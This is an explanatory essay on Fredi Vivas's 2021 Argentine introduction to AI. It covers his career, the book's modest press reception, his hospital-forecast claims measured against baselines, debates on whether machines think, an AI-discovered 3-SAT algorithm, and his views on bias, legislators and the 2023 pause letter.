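# Fredi Vivas's "¿Cómo piensan las máquinas?" (2021): its account of artificial intelligence and its reception in Argentina

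## The book, its author and its reception in Argentina

*¿Cómo piensan las máquinas? Inteligencia artificial para humanos* ("How Do Machines Think? Artificial Intelligence for Humans") is an introduction to artificial intelligence (AI) by the Argentine engineer and entrepreneur Fredi Vivas. AI means computer systems that do tasks people normally think need intelligence, such as recognising images or writing text. The Argentine publisher Galerna published the book in September 2021, fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

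The subtitle suggests that the book is meant for readers without technical training. According to a 2023 interview with Vivas, the cover shows a robot in the pose of Rodin's *Thinker*, an image the interviewer found provocative but not uncomfortable. The English version of the interview, SDGs Universities' *Fredi Vivas & the Fascination with Understanding How Machines "Think"*, is a partly machine-translated repost, so it is not a reliable record of Vivas's own wording.

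The publisher's description of Vivas's *¿Cómo piensan las máquinas?* opens with the teasing suggestion that an AI could have written the book, and not only a human in a Word document, then adds that "en parte, así fue" (in part, that is what happened). It goes on to give examples of what AI can do, such as writing essays and even books, predicting how many flu patients will reach a hospital in fifteen days' time, and spotting a fraudulent credit card payment, before turning to the technology's limits and risks. The flu example resembles a forecast that Vivas's company made for a hospital during the COVID-19 pandemic.

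The remark about machine authorship leaves open which passages a program wrote, how long they are and which program Vivas used. Vivas did not discuss this in the 2023 interview, and no table of contents or published extract has turned up that would settle it. The description and Vivas's later statements are therefore the only guides to the book's contents. How much the remark could have meant depends on what programs could do in 2021, and explaining that requires a few terms.

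### The basic terms, and language models in 2021

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written by hand. The Spanish video maker Dot CSV described it as a sub-discipline of the much broader concept of AI in Jot Down Kids' interview *Dot CSV: nos movemos hacia un futuro donde las máquinas serán capaces*, from May 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Dot CSV added that most people already encountered AI daily through recommendations on Spotify, Netflix or YouTube.

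Machine learning produces a model, a mathematical function that turns an input into a prediction or other output. A model for card fraud, the publisher's example, might take in the amount, place and time of a payment and return the probability that it is fraudulent. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples, the training data. For the fraud model, these would be past payments that a bank had already labelled honest or fraudulent. Bias is a systematic error in a model's outputs that disadvantages some group. It often comes from the training data, for instance when the bank's staff had for years been quicker to flag customers from poor districts.

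A neural network is a model made of many simple connected units, and training sets the strength of their connections. A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text and predicting again. ChatGPT runs on a language model. A prompt is the instruction a user gives to a language model or an image model.

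When the book came out, the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020. Given a few opening lines, it could continue a text in fluent paragraphs, in Spanish or English, and imitate a genre or tone. It also invented facts and tended to become incoherent over several pages. Few members of the public had used it. OpenAI still kept a waiting list in September 2021, and GPT-3 lacked the simple chat window that later made ChatGPT popular. Anyone could download GPT-2, an older and weaker model, for free. In the headline of the Jot Down Kids interview, eight months after the book, text that nobody could tell from a human's was something "we are moving towards".

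So the publisher's remark is plausible. In 2021 an author could have had a language model draft some paragraphs, but would have had to choose among the results and correct them. No program could then write a whole introduction to a technical subject accurately enough to print. "In part" may mean one demonstration passage or much more.

A later book was more open about the machine's part in the writing. The Spanish writer Jorge Carrión published *Los campos electromagnéticos* in 2023 with the collective Taller Estampa, and the book lists GPT-2 and GPT-3 as co-authors. Rodrigo (2023) called this unusual, at least among paper books, because two of the credited names come from the world of AI and are not authors. Carrión's readers can therefore see which models contributed to the text. The listing for Vivas's book names only Vivas as author and mentions the machine's contribution only in a line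 of the sales copy.

### Fredi Vivas

Vivas came to AI from journalism and teaching. According to a profile in the business daily El Cronista, he qualified as a journalist at the Universidad de Lomas de Zamora in 2002, wrote technical material for an e-learning platform and then edited a Latin American web portal for Microsoft. (The profile's footer gives August 2017, but the profile probably dates from 2018 because it includes a revenue estimate for that year.) In 2007 Vivas joined the telephone company Telefónica de Argentina as a specialist in computer training. While working there, he completed a second degree, in systems engineering, in 2013, and by 2015 he was running the company's big data projects. He also holds a teaching qualification. He had spent a decade explaining software to non-specialists before he built any AI for clients, which makes him a likely author for a book of this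 kind.

He then went to Singularity University for three months through a competition run by the Buenos Aires city government. Singularity was a private training organisation, not a conventional university, and it worked from a NASA site in Silicon Valley with Google's backing. Argentine coverage makes heavy use of the name, and the Córdoba television channel El Doce told its audience that Vivas had studied at the university of Google and NASA. While at Singularity, he won an internal contest with 42.city, a proposed marketplace for civic technology, and stayed three months longer.

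Back in Argentina, he founded RockingData in late 2017 with two friends from Telefónica, Diego Oyola and Martín Maffioli. The three also played in a band, hence the name. RockingData analyses clients' data and builds predictive models for them. At the time of the first El Cronista profile, it consisted of the three founders and six rotating freelancers, funded by US$300,000 of the founders' own money. According to a second El Cronista profile, from about 2022, it had 50 employees and still no outside capital. El Doce reported at about the same time that revenue had tripled in a year and passed a million dollars. The company says in its publicity that its clients include the online marketplace MercadoLibre, the oil company YPF and the brewer AB InBev.

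Vivas sells the technology that the book explains, and he has been frank about how the two fit together. "My business is for everyone to have access to data science," he told El Cronista in the 2022 profile, and not only fifteen companies. In 2021, the year of the book, RockingData launched a data platform for small and medium-sized firms, which seven clients were trying out when the profile appeared. Both the book and the platform were meant for people whom data science had not yet reached. His commercial interest matters when he judges how useful AI is or how worried people should be, because a reader who comes away curious and unafraid is also a more likely customer for a company like his. It is no reason to distrust the book's explanations of how a model works, which readers can check against any textbook.

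Vivas has the same double role in his teaching. He coordinates programmes on data and AI at the Universidad de San Andrés, a private university near Buenos Aires, and also gives paid workshops. Evenpro's *Ciclo Intensivo de IA* (2024), a brochure from an events agency, offers companies a course by Vivas and the innovation consultant Augusto Salvatto. The course is available in person, over a day or half a day, or as four webinars, and its price depends on the audience, the industry and the number of people. Vivas teaches the foundations of AI, a short history, the most common algorithms and a practical exercise in designing a data project. The brochure introduces him as the author of *¿Cómo piensan las máquinas?* and of a second book, *Invisible*, so by August 2024 the 2021 book was helping to promote his paid teaching.

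### Reception

Searches of the Argentine press turned up no independent reviews of the book and no reader ratings, though some may exist. The coverage found consists of profiles, one long interview, notices of talks and, more recently, business features with Vivas as an expert source.

*Artificial*, another Argentine introduction to AI, had a different reception. Written by the neuroscientist Mariano Sigman and the entrepreneur Santiago Bilinkis, it was published in 2023 by Debate, an imprint of Penguin Random House. The publisher says it offers reflections on the origin, uses and risks of AI, and explicitly not prophecies. The Spanish academic journal *Doxa Comunicación* reviewed the book in 2026. The reviewer starts with the mathematician Alan Turing's mid-twentieth-century question of whether machines can think, then goes straight to the eleventh chapter, near the end of the book, where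 Sigman and Bilinkis discuss an intelligence able to redesign its own neural structure, improve its training and rewrite its code. The reviewer treats this as one of the book's critical points.

Vivas's title is almost the same question Turing asked, and a reviewer could have challenged him on it in the same way. Several things may explain why *Artificial* drew this attention. It came out in the first year of ChatGPT, when editors wanted books on AI, while Vivas's book appeared more than a year too early for that demand. *Artificial* also had an international publisher, with an edition in Bogotá, and one of its authors was already a best-selling science writer. The record does not show how much each of these factors mattered, or how much the quality of the two books did. As a result, an outsider has tested at least part of the argument in *Artificial*, while Vivas's readers have mostly had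 to rely on what he and his publisher say.

The earliest coverage after publication was about Vivas's company, RockingData. In a profile from about 2022, El Cronista praised Vivas for making difficult things easy, which it attributed to his mix of engineering, journalism and rock music. Most of the profile covered RockingData's work for hospitals, universities and businesses, and how clients accustomed to Netflix and Amazon now expect the same service everywhere. El Doce described how Vivas ran an internet café, won a scholarship to California and came home to start a business because Argentines help one another with new projects. Vivas also recommended data science there as the profession most in demand. Neither piece mentioned the book, which was then less than eighteen months old, or disputed anything he said.

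ChatGPT changed what interviewers asked Vivas. The 2023 interview was part of a series that the education company Ticmas organised with San Andrés, Vivas's own university, so the setting was friendly. According to its introduction, the questions Vivas had asked in the book were returning with more urgency than ever. The interviewer asked whether AI would have remained science fiction without ChatGPT, why Google had not got there first, and whether the world might end up with robots doing paperwork for other robots. The interviewer also asked about danger, prompted by the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warnings and that spring's open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. Vivas replied that machines only simulate thought, and argued for teaching legislators and the public about AI.

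He and the interviewer openly disagreed once, when the interviewer suggested that writing prompts might now be a more important career than programming. Vivas doubted that prompts would last. He expected that people would soon speak to their devices instead of typing, and that ChatGPT would disappear into other products such as e-mail. He connected this with the book, where he had played with the idea that AI would dissolve into everything else until the concept itself changed. This is one of the few statements in which Vivas describes the book's content, and readers can check the 2021 forecast. Spoken requests and AI inside e-mail programs have since become ordinary, but ChatGPT has not disappeared and people still type many prompts.

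Noticias del 6 (2023), a news site in the northern province of Misiones, announced a free talk by Vivas under the book's title in the provincial capital, Posadas, on 8 June 2023. The host was Silicon Misiones, which promotes the local technology industry. The notice describes the talk as "un fascinante viaje entre la realidad y la ficción" and recommends it to young people who want to understand the world that is coming. The listed topics are the limits and risks of AI, its responsible use and the jobs of the future.

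The notice is weak evidence of how the book was received. Its paragraph on Vivas's career matches the one in Evenpro's sales brochure of the following year almost word for word, so both were evidently copied from a text that Vivas or his agents supplied. Its topics, apart from jobs, also match the questions in the publisher's description and the introduction to the San Andrés interview. The same few lines of publicity passed from the sales copy to the interview to the local news, and no journalist added a judgement on how well the book answers its questions.

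The slides from Vivas's talk *Humanos en la era de la inteligencia artificial* (2023) give some idea of how he held an audience that year. He gave the talk for CREA, an Argentine network of farmers' groups. The slides pair a photograph-like cat from the website This Cat Does Not Exist, whose pictures a neural network generates, with a real cat labelled "gato gato". They also pair a painting by the nineteenth-century Russian artist Ivan Kramskoi with an image from the program Midjourney, and a poem by the Venezuelan Rafael Cadenas with machine-made verses about what love is. Each work appears before its maker is revealed, so listeners can find out for themselves how poorly they can tell the difference. The publisher had done something similar two years earlier by hinting to prospective readers that a machine had written part of the book, but it never gave them the answer.

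By 2026 the press was again presenting Vivas as a businessman, in coverage of AI adoption. A long feature in El Cronista examines why so many Argentine companies talk about AI and so few get results from it. It cites a survey by the Universidad Di Tella and the research foundation Fundar from August and September 2025, which found that 27.5% of workers used AI for their jobs, and 71% of those used it only to look things up. Only 16% reported an official strategy where they worked. The economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati concludes that the gap between talk and reality is enormous. El Cronista presents Vivas as agreeing and mentions both of his books when introducing him.

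The agreement is only partial. Vivas told the paper that most people in every Argentine company use AI, whether they admit it or not, but he gave no number of his own. His claim is hard to reconcile with the 27.5% figure unless workers hide their use from pollsters or he has in mind the large firms that hire him. He does share Levy Yeyati's view that the use is shallow. He worries that inflated hopes will end in disappointment and turn companies against serious work with data and machine learning. He said that managers who see AI as magic will get nothing out of it, and that they should start with the business problem and stop asking which model is the most advanced.

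This is sensible advice, and it also describes what RockingData sells. The same feature presents the insurer Life Seguros as a success, with 30% of its transactions now going through an automated claims system, compared with the 15% the company had hoped for. It also mentions that the insurer's parent group has hired RockingData to speed up its data strategy. Another short piece in El Cronista, from April 2026 or earlier, does not mention the book but gives Vivas's list of what holds companies back: a shortage of skills, old software that does not work with new software, and doubts about whether anyone can trust the results.

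In June 2026 the Mendoza newspaper Los Andes ran at least four pieces about a conference on AI in business where Vivas was the main speaker. Laciar announced the event in *La inteligencia artificial dejó de ser futuro*. On 17 June Laciar, in *Fredi Vivas, a fondo*, headlined his statement that AI had become a business decision, and on 23 June Laciar, in *Fredi Vivas en Ciclo Pilares*, reported him calling Mendoza the kind of place where AI has a real and measurable effect. Chiani's report of the talk itself, *Fredi Vivas en Ciclo Pilares*, on 25 June, leads with the more sober claim that AI is "una herramienta, pero no un diferencial", a tool that does not by itself set a company apart. The headlines and opening summaries of all four pieces call him a specialist or simply give his name, and none of them mentions the book.

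## How machines learn, and whether they think

Vivas told El Cronista in about 2022 that machine learning uses patterns in past data to predict what comes next, and that a person then decides what to do. In the slides for his 2023 talk to farmers, he presented the same idea as four questions: what happened, why it happened, what will happen and what action to take. According to the slides, analysts study the past, while data scientists build models to anticipate the future.

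### The hospital forecast

His main example is a forecast that RockingData made during the COVID-19 lockdown for the hospital with the second-highest number of cases in Argentina. El Cronista does not name the hospital, but it is almost certainly the Güemes clinic, because in the 2023 interview Vivas mentioned a project to predict COVID cases there. The publisher's flu example is also a fifteen-day forecast.

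RockingData began with anonymous emergency room records and the number of COVID patients already admitted. Vivas has not said which algorithm the company used, but such forecasts are usually made the same way. For each past date, the program matches what the hospital knew that day, such as how many people had come in with a fever, to the number of admissions fifteen days later. Training adjusts the model until its forecasts come close to those known results. The developers then test it on dates left out of training, because a model can fit its training data well and still fail on new cases. The hospital can then enter current figures and get a projection for the next fifteen days.

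Managers used the projection to plan wards, emergency shifts, staff leave and supplies. Vivas told El Cronista that his company steps away from the technology completely at this point, because only people can act on the result. This division of work makes sense, since a forecast of 40 admissions does not settle whether to cancel a nurse's holiday. That depends on how much worse it is to lack a bed than to have one empty. *Diez preguntas frecuentes y urgentes sobre Inteligencia Artificial*, a guide by the Argentine computer scientists Gómez, Martínez López and colleagues, adds that such systems return whatever is most probable given their training data, with no guarantee that it is certain or fair.

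El Cronista reports that the algorithm had "98% de precisión" but does not define the term. In machine learning, precision usually means the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. That measure suits a model that flags fraudulent payments, but not one that predicts a number of patients. The newspaper probably meant accuracy in the everyday sense, which could be measured in several ways.

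As a hypothetical example, if the model predicted 490 admissions over fifteen days and 500 patients came, its total would be 98% right. But its daily predictions could still be far off. If it predicted 20 patients on Monday and 40 on Tuesday, and the reverse happened, the two-day total would be exact, but the hospital would be 20 beds short on Monday. The 98% could also mean that the model gave a range for each day and the true number fell within it on 98% of days. A range of 5 to 100 patients could easily meet that standard, but it would be too wide to help the hospital plan.

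Even a well-defined score means little without a baseline, a simple rule that anyone could use instead of the model. The usual baseline is to assume that nothing will change. The table shows this baseline for two invented cases. The score is 100% minus the error as a percentage of actual admissions.

| Invented case | Last 15 days | Next 15 days | Model's forecast | Model's score | "No change" score |
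|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period | 495 | 500 | 490 | 98% | 99% |
| Start of a wave | 300 | 500 | 490 | 98% | 60% |

The hospital would have done slightly better without the model in the quiet period, but the same 98% would have been an excellent result at the start of a wave.

Researchers who forecast admissions routinely make this comparison. In *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions*, Meakin, Abbott and colleagues (2022) tested forecasts for English hospital groups up to 14 days ahead. All their models beat the no-change rule in most situations, though each model was sometimes the best and sometimes the worst. They also explain that forecasting two weeks ahead is difficult because it requires predicting infections as well as admissions. Earlier studies had found that infections in the community predict admissions only four to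 seven days later.

Flu forecasters in the United States had more trouble beating the baseline. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* covers forecasts of hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead. Only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season, and 12 of 18 did in the second.

Two Argentine studies give examples of checkable predictions, although both concern cases in a whole area, not admissions to one hospital. *Evaluación cuantitativa de un modelo SEIR para predecir casos de COVID-19* (Pereyra Irujo, Velázquez and Perinetti, 2023) evaluates a model that had produced public forecasts about 15 days ahead for the district around Mar del Plata. With the model's original settings, the true number fell outside the predicted range almost 40% of the time. Better settings, chosen with hindsight, cut this to under 15%, partly by widening the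 range. Mendoza (2022) predicted 18,640 cases in Tucumán over 21 days, about 9% fewer than the 20,400 reported.

RockingData may have done much better than this, but nobody outside the company can tell without a definition and a baseline. Vivas was more modest in 2023, when he said that the forecast, perfect or not, was much better than having no idea what might happen, and that the same method could work for dengue. That is true, but the no-change rule is also better than having no idea, and it takes no effort.

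### Language models and the cost of training

In the same 2023 interview, published by SDGs Universities, Vivas said that anyone can start developing AI at home with Python, a free programming language, but that training is expensive and complicated. He attributed ChatGPT's advantage to the amount of text it was trained on, which he said included all of Wikipedia, 17 billion web pages and every programming blog in the world. OpenAI has not published a full list of the training data, so these figures are best read as an illustration of scale.

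His distinction between programming a model and training it is sound. A few hundred lines of code can describe the structure of a language model, but GPT-3 contains 175 billion internal numbers, which training repeatedly adjusts as the model works through the text. That takes a very large number of specialised chips. Vivas's researchers told him that RockingData could have built something like GPT, and the question was what it would have cost. He explained OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft in the same way, since Microsoft owns a cloud, a network of data centres whose computing power it rents out. Gómez and colleagues also call development costly, counting the work of processing and labelling data as well as the machines.

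Vivas knew people in Argentina who were building ChatGPT-style systems that worked well. He did not say whether they had trained them from scratch or adapted a model someone else had trained, which is far cheaper. He also expected Google to catch up with OpenAI. Google had invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and had been collecting data since 1998. It did become one of OpenAI's main competitors, after renaming its chatbot Bard as Gemini.

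### The argument that machines only simulate thought

Bard led the conversation to the question in the book's title. Vivas recalled that an engineer had attributed a life of its own to LaMDA, the Google model on which Bard then ran. The interviewer asked how dangerous AI was, and Vivas answered with an argument that can be set out like this:

1. A machine takes in its surroundings and uses them to simulate a kind of intelligence.
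2. It cannot feel emotions or have anything like consciousness.
3. Real thinking and learning require more than a simulation. (Vivas did not say this, but his conclusion depends on it.)
4. Machines therefore neither think nor learn, and people who use those words of them are simplifying.

Alan Turing would have disagreed that imitation counts against the machine. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he found the question of whether machines can think too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. If the machine does well enough, Turing saw no useful reason to deny that it thinks. He also considered the objection that a machine would have no feelings, and replied that nobody can directly observe another person's feelings either, yet we politely assume that other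 people think.

In his 2023 slides, Vivas sums up Turing's question as how to tell a machine from a human being, and the talk's guessing games with cats and poems are a simplified version of Turing's test. Turing saw success in the game as a reason to credit the machine with thought, but Vivas sees it as a sign of how good a simulation can be. The LaMDA episode supports Vivas, because the engineer judged by conversation, and a model that has learned from human writing will produce sentences about feelings whether or not it has any.

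The claim that machines do not learn is harder to defend. The definition in most textbooks comes from the American computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who wrote in 1997 that a program learns if its performance at a task, by some measure, improves with experience. In the hospital case, the task is to forecast admissions, the measure is the size of the error and the experience is the set of past records. If the error shrinks as the records accumulate, the model has learned by this definition, which does not require emotion.

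Vivas could answer that he meant learning as people do it. Gómez and colleagues make this narrower claim, that these systems do not learn or reason as humans do, and it is easier to support. The hospital model needs many examples to find one pattern and cannot apply it to anything else. Pereira (2025), in *La Antropomorfización de las Máquinas*, also warns that words such as "learning" and "memory" can mislead when applied to AI. But a difference in how machines learn does not mean that they don't learn. *Aprendizaje automagico*, a popular book on machine learning, describes learning as changing one's choices as more information comes in, and suggests that humans may no longer be the only ones who do this constantly. In the same answer, Vivas also used a word at least as human as the ones he was correcting when he said that machines "understand" their surroundings.

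His best support comes from the American philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a man locked in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back good answers without understanding any of it. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, just as simulating a storm on a computer does not make anybody wet.

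Critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese even if he does not. The storm comparison also has a problem, because although a simulated storm is not wet, a simulated addition gives a real sum. The dispute therefore depends on whether thinking is more like weather or more like arithmetic. Searle thought that thinking depended on the biological powers of the brain. Vivas offered no view on this in 2023, and without one, calling what machines do a "simulation" does not settle whether they think.

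He also weakened his case by adding that we do not really know what consciousness is. If we do not, he cannot know that a machine is unable to have anything like it. This does not make machine consciousness likely, and he could still have said that fluent answers are poor evidence of an inner life. That position would have been more cautious than the one he took, and in keeping with the caution he had urged at the start.

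### A living body and a better pupil

Miguel Benasayag, an Argentine psychoanalyst and researcher in biology, and the essayist Ariel Pennisi reach Vivas's conclusion by a different argument. *El cerebro no piensa, piensa el cuerpo* (Benasayag and Pennisi, 2024) contains extracts from their book, whose title translates as "Artificial Intelligence Does Not Think (Neither Does the Brain)". They argue that thinking belongs to a living body in a particular situation, and that the brain is indispensable to it but only one element among others. They concede that if thinking were merely calculation inside the brain, machines would already be far superior.

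They give the example of a poem about a sunset. ChatGPT can write one in any style, but a sunset is beautiful only to a living being who takes part in it, and the text becomes a poem only when such a being reads it. Meaning also depends on history. Social struggles have given the word "woman" associations such as "engineer" and "feminist", while ChatGPT finds only the statistical traces those struggles left in texts. The authors admit that people are on autopilot most of the time, and that they then work in much the same way as ChatGPT.

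Benasayag and Pennisi's view that only a living body can think fills the gap in Vivas's argument by explaining what a simulation lacks. But no test could count against this view, because a machine without a living body fails by definition, whatever it does. Benasayag and Pennisi do mention one limit on ability. They claim that ChatGPT could never grasp a historical break, such as painters turning away from figurative art around 1900, but they offer no experiment to support this.

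Benasayag is less reassuring than Vivas, who holds that knowing how the machine works helps people lose their fear. He told Liaudat (2024), in *We are witnessing a massive delegation of brain functions to machines*, that people are handing over mental work faster than their brains can adapt. He cited a study of new taxi drivers in which a Paris group used satellite navigation for three years and a London group did not. The brain regions that map space and time were less developed in the Paris drivers. The comparison is weak as he describes it, since the two groups also worked in different cities, but it illustrates his concern that machines can change people physically even though, in his view, they do not think.

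In *Artificial*, Sigman and Bilinkis are more interested in what machines can do. *Artificial. La nueva Inteligencia y el contorno de la humano* (Miranda Baires, 2025), a favourable review from El Salvador, quotes their reply to the common belief that machines cannot surpass the people who designed and trained them. They write that pupils surpass their teachers all the time, and that a neural network can detect features people cannot distinguish and discover things nobody taught it. People tell the network what to maximise, and it learns how to do that. One of the review's examples is AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and the board game Go by playing against itself.

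Board games have fixed rules and a clear winner, so success at them doesn't necessarily extend to open questions. A result from October 2026 provides a much stronger test.

### An algorithm that nobody taught

3-SAT is a puzzle about variables that can be true or false. Each condition lists three options, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and at least one must hold. The task is to find out whether any combination of values meets every condition. With n variables there are 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, which is about a thousand for ten variables and a 31-digit number for a hundred.

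Faster methods than trying every combination already existed, but their running time still grew as 2<sup>cn</sup>, where c is a fixed number above zero. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no algorithm could avoid this kind of growth, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Researchers then used this proposal, the exponential-time hypothesis, to argue that many other problems must be hard too.

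The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose exponent falls below any fixed fraction of n for large enough puzzles. An internal research version of Anthropic's language model Claude found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in the process. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI's AI independently refuted the hypothesis. Both companies produced versions of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

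Sigman and Bilinkis's claim also holds in this case, which isn't a game. Claude had learned from human mathematics, but no human could have taught it this algorithm, because nobody had one. People are now studying the algorithm. According to the listing for Anthropic's paper, they understand "some parts" of it. Within days, two researchers had posted simpler proofs of their own.

None of this shows whether Claude has a mind, because Lean would accept the proof whether or not Claude experienced anything during the search. Searle and Benasayag can therefore accept the proof and keep their positions. But Vivas's use of the word "simulation" establishes less than it seemed to in 2023. A simulated proof that passes every check is a proof, just as a simulated addition gives a real sum, so readers were wrong if they took "only a simulation" to mean a limit on what machines can achieve.

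Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, expects the new algorithm will never beat the programs people already use for such puzzles in practice. He also believes AI will not by itself find the techniques needed to resolve P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. But he has given up predicting what AI will prove next. In 2022 he had thought it a distant dream that AI would fill in the details of his proofs, and he did not imagine that within five years it would find proofs itself.

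### Dissolving AI and disappearing prompts

Vivas recalled in 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared, that the book had forecast AI would blend into everything else. His recollection is the only source for this forecast, so the 2021 wording may have been less definite.

The technology has spread much as he describes. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, notes that many companies use AI to sort job applicants, that some let it conduct the first interview, and that many academic recommendation letters now seem machine-written. But the concept of AI has not disappeared into other products as electricity did, as the 2026 conference in Mendoza on AI in business shows. Companies still advertise AI by name, whereas nobody now advertises a lamp as electric.

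In 2023 he suggested, more boldly, that speech would replace written prompts, though he was unsure whether this would take years, months or weeks. His example was asking Alexa or Siri for a text in the style of Borges. Sigman and Bilinkis predicted the opposite that year. Miranda Baires quotes them as writing that giving good instructions would soon be a fundamental skill, and that the more information a user provides, the better the answer.

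Written prompts were still in use in 2026, even for advanced work. In a post updated that August, Anthropic describes how Claude doubted that it could make progress on a mathematical problem and reached its result "after some encouraging prompts". In November, Fortnow worried that universities hiring theorists based on AI-assisted papers might be rewarding good prompting. He offered no measurements, but his worry makes sense only if prompting was still a skill.

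Someone who asks aloud for a text in the style of Borges still has to know what to ask for and say it clearly, so speech was never likely to remove the need for skill in prompting. The 3-SAT result suggests another way prompting could become less important, because Claude found the core of the algorithm without anyone guiding it along the way.

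## The dangers Vivas names and the remedies he proposes

In its description of the book, the publisher asks what AI's limits and risks are and leaves the answers to the book. Outside the book, Vivas answers most fully in the 2023 interview that SDGs Universities reposted. ChatGPT had appeared by then, so his answer may differ from what he wrote in 2021.

Vivas began by playing down alarm about artificial intelligence. He said that any intelligence that isn't human arouses suspicion, perhaps because people think of intelligence as theirs alone. Most of the dangers he then named are everyday ones, such as a product that some customers cannot use or a law written by people who don't understand the technology.

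### Bias and exclusion

Vivas mentioned bias only in passing, saying that philosophers at RockingData work on reducing it. He gave no example of it, but his example of exclusion shows how bias can arise. He imagined an app that transfers money by voice and asked whether it would understand him if he were dyslexic or elderly.

A speech recognition model learns from recordings. If few of the speakers are old, training does little to correct the model's mistakes with old voices, and a good overall score can hide the problem. Suppose 95 of every 100 customers are under 70, and the app gets 98% of their requests right but only 60% of the requests from the other five. If everyone uses it equally often, its overall score is 96%, and the developers may well release it even though it gets two in five of the older customers' requests wrong. When money is involved, a misheard word can do more harm than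 a failed request, and the Spanish words *sesenta* (sixty) and *setenta* (seventy) differ by only one consonant.

In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues measured gaps of this kind by testing speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. The systems made about 35 errors per hundred words with Black speakers and 19 with white speakers. The researchers thought the likely cause was too few recordings of Black speakers in the training data.

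Dyslexia is a less suitable example, because it mainly affects reading and spelling. A dyslexic customer may find speaking easier than typing, unless the app also makes them read a long confirmation on screen. A customer who stammers would have been a better example of the danger.

### Lawmakers, jobs and misuse

Vivas's example of poor oversight was the affair involving Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users for political campaigns. When US senators questioned Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, in April 2018, one asked how the company could survive if its users did not pay. Zuckerberg answered that it ran ads. Vivas said the legislators plainly did not understand what they were asking. When the interviewer remarked that the same had happened with TikTok, Vivas replied that it would keep happening.

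The hearing was embarrassing, but not every legislator has to be an expert. Staff can supply the knowledge, and the US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment for this purpose until it stopped funding the office in 1995. The affair was also largely about who may share personal data, which lawmakers can regulate without knowing how a model works.

Vivas said less about jobs. He listed them among the things large language models might change in ways nobody yet understood, but he did not say which jobs or how many. The organisers of his talk that June were more hopeful, according to Noticias del 6, and promised that it would cover future jobs in AI.

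When the interviewer worried about a bureaucracy run by robots, Vivas replied that people picture something like the Terminator, but that the world is already full of software robots. One transfers the money when somebody pays in a shop, another recommends films, and the navigation app Waze guides drivers home. He seemed more bothered by work that nobody had automated. A colleague in health care had told him that entering the details of an accident takes 22 minutes, and he complained that people can follow a food delivery in real time but not an ambulance. Vivas did not discuss the possibility that faster data entry, while helping accident victims, could also eliminate clerks' jobs.

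His most general warning was that AI is a tool that people can use for good or bad purposes. He again cited only Cambridge Analytica as an example of misuse. The example fits, because a model that predicts what somebody will click on can help to sell a film or to target political propaganda.

### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Vivas saw two possible motives for the letter. Elon Musk was launching a competitor to OpenAI and may have wanted to pause his rivals' work, or the aim may have been to gain time because nobody yet understood how such models would affect society, work and the law.

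The suspicion about Musk had some basis. He had co-founded OpenAI and left it, and he registered a new AI company, X.AI, about two weeks before the letter appeared. The letter's terms would also have suited a latecomer, who could have gone on training up to the level of GPT-4 while OpenAI paused. But Vivas overstated Musk's part by calling it "Elon Musk's letter". Thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had no plans to launch a rival chatbot. Musk's motives also have no bearing on whether a pause was a good idea.

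Vivas added that Musk could hardly want to stop AI altogether, since Tesla's cars depend on it. The signatories, however, stated that the pause applied only to the race towards ever larger models, not to AI development in general.

Vivas's more charitable reading is close to the text. The signatories worried about propaganda and job losses, and they called for new regulators, audits and liability rules. Vivas spoke of effects that society did not yet understand, but he left out the signatories' gravest concern, that the makers of these machines might fail to control them. They wrote that laboratories were racing to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control", and they asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation.

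### Training, mixed teams and ethical guidance

Vivas's main remedy in 2023 was education. He said AI training should be compulsory for legislators and for society as a whole, but he did not say who would teach it or what would happen to people who refused. He sells such courses himself. The European Union adopted a narrower version in its 2024 AI Act, which requires companies that build or use AI to make sure their staff know enough about it. Training could help a senator ask Zuckerberg a better question, but it would not help the elderly customer, whose problem is caused by the app.

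His second remedy, mixed teams, is better suited to that problem. He wanted technologists to work with people from other professions, and said that RockingData needed people who know about law, politics and psychology in addition to its philosophers. On the payment app, a psychologist might notice that older customers give up after two failed attempts, and a lawyer might ask who pays for a misheard transfer. Vivas gave no example of such a colleague changing a product.

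Hiring these people also does not guarantee that anyone listens to them. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

For guidance on responsible AI, Vivas pointed to a framework from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. He said it was the only guidance available and that UNESCO had produced it a year earlier, after studying good practice in 150 countries for two years. Before that, he said, developers had to work out for themselves what to watch for.

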